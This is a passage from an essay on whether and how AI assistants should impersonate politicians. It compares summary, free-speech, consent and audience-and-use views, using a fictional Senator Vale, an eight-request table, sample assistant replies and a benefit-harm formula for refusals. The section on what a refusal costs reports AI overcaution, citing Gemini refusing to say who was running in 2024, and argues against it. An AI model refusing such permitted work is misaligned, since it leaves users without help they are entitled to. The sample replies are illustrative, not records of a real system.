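On this account, people have an "authority interest" in deciding who may use their face and voice to produce new performances. A deepfake violates that interest even if the scene it shows is accurate, nobody is deceived and nobody else ever sees it. Labelling the deepfake doesn't help, because admitting to a forgery doesn't undo it. The theory fits the Schumer advertisement very well, because the committee forged a performance of words he had really said.

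A consent rule could let officeholders veto criticism. Vale would approve a bot that praised her and refuse one that asked why her cap spared the dairy industry. Laws can create the same problem. Reason's *AI Fraud Act Could Outlaw Parodies, Political Cartoons, and More* warned that the No AI FRAUD Act, a bill in Congress to protect people's likenesses and voices, was broad enough to apply to a *Saturday Night Live* skit about Trump.

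*Deepfakes at Face Value* responds by distinguishing depiction from simulation. An animator who draws a crude caricature of a politician uses their own skill to interpret him and needs no permission. Deepfake software uses the politician's face or voice as raw material and makes him appear to perform. Critics may therefore draw, quote and ridicule Vale, so long as they don't simulate her.

A typed answer is hard to classify because it uses neither Vale's face nor her voice. A model fine-tuned on her speeches comes closer to processing her than one that writes a sketch from general knowledge, but a human impressionist studies her speeches too. The theory's central examples are also pornographic. Many people would agree that a private sexual deepfake wrongs its subject, but it is much less plausible that a student wrongs Vale by practising against a labelled imitation at home.

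Consent is a crude test for politicians in any case. An essay in Tech Policy Press sorts all digital duplicates by whether the person is alive and whether they agreed. Serving politicians are all alive, so only agreement separates the cases, and the student's practice partner falls into the same category as the false Marco Rubio. Consent also doesn't protect voters. If Vale agrees to a bot that speaks for her, she waives only her own complaint, and a farmer whom it misinforms still has one.

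### Think about who will read it

The fourth view draws on *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023), which argues that people communicate well when they can identify the real context of a message and protect the message from reuse outside that context. Context here means who is communicating, why, where, when and how.

Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds* imitated news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Some listeners believed it, though newspapers exaggerated the panic. Broadcasters afterwards repeated their disclaimers more often, which helps anyone who tunes in late. People who see only a screenshot of a chat can miss a disclaimer in much the same way.

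Jain and colleagues deliberately leave the content of a message out of their definition. An assistant has to consider content when imitating a politician, because explaining committee procedure in that politician's voice carries very different risks from discussing a pending bill. Hurshman and colleagues provide a basis for this by treating simulations of real people as tools for particular settings rather than a general-purpose technology. An assistant would then consider the audience, whether the label will stay with the text when it is copied, and whether the text takes a position on a current issue.

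An assistant can't see where its text will go. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that when developers build on its models, the assistant "has no way of knowing" whether a separate user exists or what that user sees. Users can also lie about their plans.

An assistant can, however, consider whether a stranger who saw only its paragraph would believe that Vale had said or decided something. If not, where the paragraph ends up matters much less. If so, the assistant can move the label into the sentence, keep the character off the live issue or choose another form. A determined forger can still delete the label, but he then has to do the forging himself. The remaining weakness is that judging case by case is less predictable than a flat ban and gives a model's political bias more influence.

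### Eight requests

The table applies each view to eight requests from users who show no sign of bad intent. It extends the consent view to text, which is stricter than *Deepfakes at Face Value* requires.

| Request | Summary view | Free-speech view | Consent view | Audience-and-use view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate practice against Vale | Give her record and her side's best arguments | Play her | Refuse unless she agrees | Play her, but invent no vote |
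| Classroom simulation | Write briefing cards for pupils | Play her | Ask her, or invent a senator | Play her, with a label on every speech |
| Comic sketch | Mock an invented senator instead | Write it | Write it, as caricature | Write it, absurd throughout |
| Realistic press quotation | Offer her real words | Write it unless deception is evident | Write it only for her office | Refuse, except as a marked draft for her office |
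| Prediction on a pending bill | Infer from her record, in the third person | Predict in any voice | Predict in the third person | Predict in the third person, caveat first |
| Vale's own campaign bot | Speak as the campaign's assistant | Speak as Vale if voters know it is AI | Speak as Vale | Disclose, and keep to documented positions |
| An opponent's Vale bot | Compare records, with links | Speak as Vale if voters know it is AI | Refuse | Compare records, with links |
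| A diplomat's rehearsal | Brief the diplomat on the minister | Play the minister | Refuse unless the minister agrees | Play the minister, and mark the guesswork |

The prediction causes the least disagreement, because a third-person forecast doesn't put words in Vale's mouth. The rehearsals and the bots cause the most.

### Practising against someone who isn't there

Politicians have long rehearsed against stand-ins. Before the 2016 presidential debates, an aide, Philippe Reines, played Donald Trump for Hillary Clinton, and nobody thought he needed Trump's permission. If a human aide may do this, it is difficult to argue on Vale's behalf that a student may not do it with software.

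Software changes the exercise, though. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who practises on a model of the interviewer. The applicant can try one style after another, learn that the interviewer keeps dogs and went through a difficult divorce, and work both into the conversation. People usually reveal something of themselves while learning about someone else, but a person rehearsing with a model risks nothing. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare this to repeating a "time loop", as in the film *Groundhog Day*. It may also be unfair if only one side has the model.

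These worries are weaker for a debate about public votes. An opponent who has learned Vale's arguments will probably give the audience a better debate, and Vale can use a general assistant too. Learning how to upset her won't improve the debate, so an assistant should build the character from her public conduct and leave out private matters such as a divorce.

It could begin like this:

> I'll play a simulated Senator Vale, based on her vote for the subsidy cap two years ago and her remarks in committee. She hasn't announced a position on the current bill, so the character won't take one. You can type "pause" if you want me to stop playing her.

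The character can then argue hard:

> I voted for the last cap, and I told the committee that big operations can carry their own risk. Why do you want a family with two hundred acres to help insure a company with twenty thousand?

The vote and the remark about risk are Vale's, and the acreage is only an illustration. If the student asks how she will vote, the character can reply "I haven't announced a position", which is accurate and gives the student practice against an evasive opponent. If the student keeps pressing, the assistant should leave the part:

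> I'm stepping out of character because Vale hasn't said how she'll vote and I would be making up her answer. I can argue for or against the bill as an invented senator instead. Which side would help you more?

At the end of the role-play, the assistant can list which arguments came from the politician's record and which it supplied itself. This takes a minute and makes the student less likely to quote an invented line in the real debate.

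A classroom has more spectators, and some of them will arrive late or start paying attention halfway through. If the assistant plays Vale there, it should put "Simulated Vale" at the start of every speech. It would be better, however, to follow the summary view and have the assistant write a briefing card for each senator, with sources, so that the pupils can play the parts. They will probably learn more from defending Vale's vote themselves than from watching the assistant do it. An invented senator would be enough for a lesson on how committees work, but not for one on the pupils' own representative.

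A consent rule works worst in the diplomat's case, because asking a foreign minister for permission would tell her that the other side was preparing, and perhaps for what. The diplomat may also mistake a fluent guess for knowledge, which is the same danger as with the CIA's virtual presidents that The New York Times described. In an interview for Fortune (2024), Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that analysts had to be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". That is very hard to do when the assistant stays in character and never cites its sources.

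One remedy is to rehearse against several versions of the same person. For a fictional dispute over fishing, the assistant might offer this:

> I can play the minister three ways. In each, she defends the catch limits she announced in March (source below). Her public statements don't show whether she would trade those limits for access to your ports, so she refuses in one version, bargains in another and makes a new demand in the third.

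The diplomat then prepares for uncertainty about the minister rather than for the model's top guess. The assistant should keep its notes on sources separate from the character's speeches, so that the diplomat can delete the dialogue without losing the evidence.

### The sketch and the press quotation

Someone who asks for a sketch about Vale gets little from a sketch about an invented senator, because satire needs its target. The free-speech view is right about this case, and even the consent view allows caricature. The assistant's real task is to write something funny that will not mislead anyone when it is cut up:

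> Senator Vale called a goat as her first witness. The goat asked permission to revise its remarks, then ate them. "Big operations can carry their own risk," the senator told a very large bull, who asked to speak to his insurer.

The only line in the sketch that could pass as a real quotation is one Vale really said. The sketch also makes fun of her actual policy, so if she objects, she will be defending her own record.

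The realistic quotation to reporters is different, even if the user has a respectable purpose. Under the free-speech view an assistant would write it unless it saw a plan to deceive, but it usually can't see the plan, and the finished sentence would mislead a stranger whatever the user intended. A good refusal is short and offers something useful:

> I can't write this as something Vale told reporters, because anyone who saw it on its own would think it was real. Her actual words in committee were "big operations can carry their own risk" (link). I can write a news paragraph that quotes them, or give your line to an invented senator. If you work for her, I can draft a statement for her to approve.

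This does not accuse the user of anything. A teacher who wants to show pupils how fake quotations work can use the invented senator, because pupils can still see how the weekday and the crowd of reporters make the quotation convincing. A novelist can usually use the invented senator too, but one who needs the real Vale can have her speak in a plainly fictional scene, which is harder to pass off as news than a single quotation.

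Anyone can claim to work for Vale, so the draft should open with "Draft for Senator Vale's approval: not yet her statement". That line is easy for a real press officer to delete, and a forger would have to remove it deliberately to pass the draft off as her statement.

### How to mark a prediction

When a user asks how Vale will vote on the farm bill, "I don't know" is accurate but not very helpful. The assistant has evidence, and it can show how far the evidence goes:

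> I'm guessing from one earlier vote that Senator Vale will support the cap in the farm bill. She hasn't announced a position. Two years ago she voted to cap subsidies for the largest farms and defended the vote in committee (links). The new cap is stricter, and I found nothing from her about the difference. I searched on 4 June.

The reply starts with "my guess" so that cropping the end can't remove those words. It includes "one earlier vote" to show how little evidence there is, and the date so that anyone who finds the answer in July can see it may be out of date. It gives no motive because nothing in her record explains her silence.

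When a prediction rests mainly on the politician's party, the assistant should say so. In Kreutner and colleagues' European study, the best model correctly named a political group's majority position in about 86 per cent of cases, although it never predicted that a group would mostly abstain. An assistant that has found nothing on Vale herself could reasonably write "most senators in her party will probably support the bill, but I found nothing that shows what she will do". It should not shorten that to "Vale will probably support the bill", which suggests that the assistant has evidence about her in particular.

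Such a forecast may annoy Vale, but reporters publish similar ones all the time. She can ignore it more easily than a false quotation because it is openly someone else's opinion.

### A bot for the candidate and a bot for her rival

Vale's consent to a campaign bot removes her objection to it but not the risk to voters. Hobbes thought that people were not bound by agreements their representatives made beyond the authority they had been given. Voters are unlikely to make that distinction. If Vale's official bot promises to keep a hospital open, they will expect her to keep it open, even if she never authorised the promise.

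The summary view favours a bot that speaks as the campaign's assistant, as Ashley did. When a voter asks about something the campaign has not covered, it might reply:

> I'm an AI assistant for the Vale campaign. The senator hasn't published a position on deep-sea mining, so I can't give you one. Would you like me to send your question to her staff?

This only works if someone on Vale's staff reads the questions. If the campaign insists on a bot that speaks as "I", it should limit the first person to sentences she has approved and have the bot use the third person for everything else.

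The consent view's worst feature is that it would have let Don Beyer decline the debate and also forbid DonBot, his rival Bentley Hensel's bot. The free-speech view would allow DonBot because Hensel was open about it, but that leaves a candidate in control of his opponent's answers.

An assistant can help such a challenger without playing the incumbent. It could set out what the incumbent has said on each subject, with dates and links, and list the questions he has not answered. The challenger could read these out beside an empty chair, and the incumbent could not block any of this. Pointing out unanswered questions is a fairer way to criticise an absent candidate than inventing answers, and probably more effective.

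### What a refusal costs

A refusal can seem harmless to the company that makes it, because nobody publicises debate practice that didn't happen, but the user still loses the practice. Vale can hire someone to play her opponent, but a student or a first-time challenger probably can't. Refusing to joke about officeholders also benefits them. Refusals hurt voters too in 2024, when Gemini would not even tell them who was running.

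An assistant should help when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. If B is the benefit of a useful reply, H the harm if the text misleads the public, and p the probability that it does, then helping is worthwhile when (1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently when p < B / (B + H). If one misleading text does as much harm as a hundred practice sessions do good, an assistant should refuse to practise only if more than about one session in a hundred (1/101) would mislead the public.

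Nobody knows the real values, but they clearly differ between requests. A private rehearsal with no invented vote is unlikely to mislead the public. A realistic press quotation is far more likely to mislead people, and it has little benefit if an invented senator would work as well. H also rises just before an election, when Vale has no time to correct a false report. By contrast, a student whose request is refused can usually rephrase it or argue with a friend instead.

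The formula leaves out the options between helping fully and refusing. A label inside the text lowers p without losing much of B, and a sourced summary keeps part of B with less risk. An assistant should consider these before it declines. If it declines, it should name the part it won't write and write the rest. Users who get a lecture with a refusal mainly learn to hide their purpose next time or take the request to a more permissive model.

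### The same treatment for both parties

An assistant can apply any of the four views unfairly. A company can check for this by changing the politician's name in a request. Suppose Senator Marsh, also fictional, belongs to the other party and voted against Vale's cap. If the assistant will play Vale in a rehearsal, it should play Marsh with equal care. A sketch about Marsh should be about as sharp as the one about Vale. Jokes about votes are easier to match than jokes about each party's supporters. Anthropic's prompt makes Claude wary of humour that relies on stereotypes, including those of majority groups.

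An assistant can treat two politicians equally and still give different answers about them. If Marsh has announced his vote and Vale has not, the assistant should report his and label any prediction of hers as a guess. If Marsh has changed his mind twice, an accurate summary will make him look less consistent than Vale, and the assistant shouldn't invent a change of mind for her to make the two look alike.

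The check should cover both obscure and famous politicians, and include both refusals and answers. Users can't do much of this themselves because each sees only the reply to their own request, so the companies would have to run the pairs in bulk and publish the results, including the sketches.
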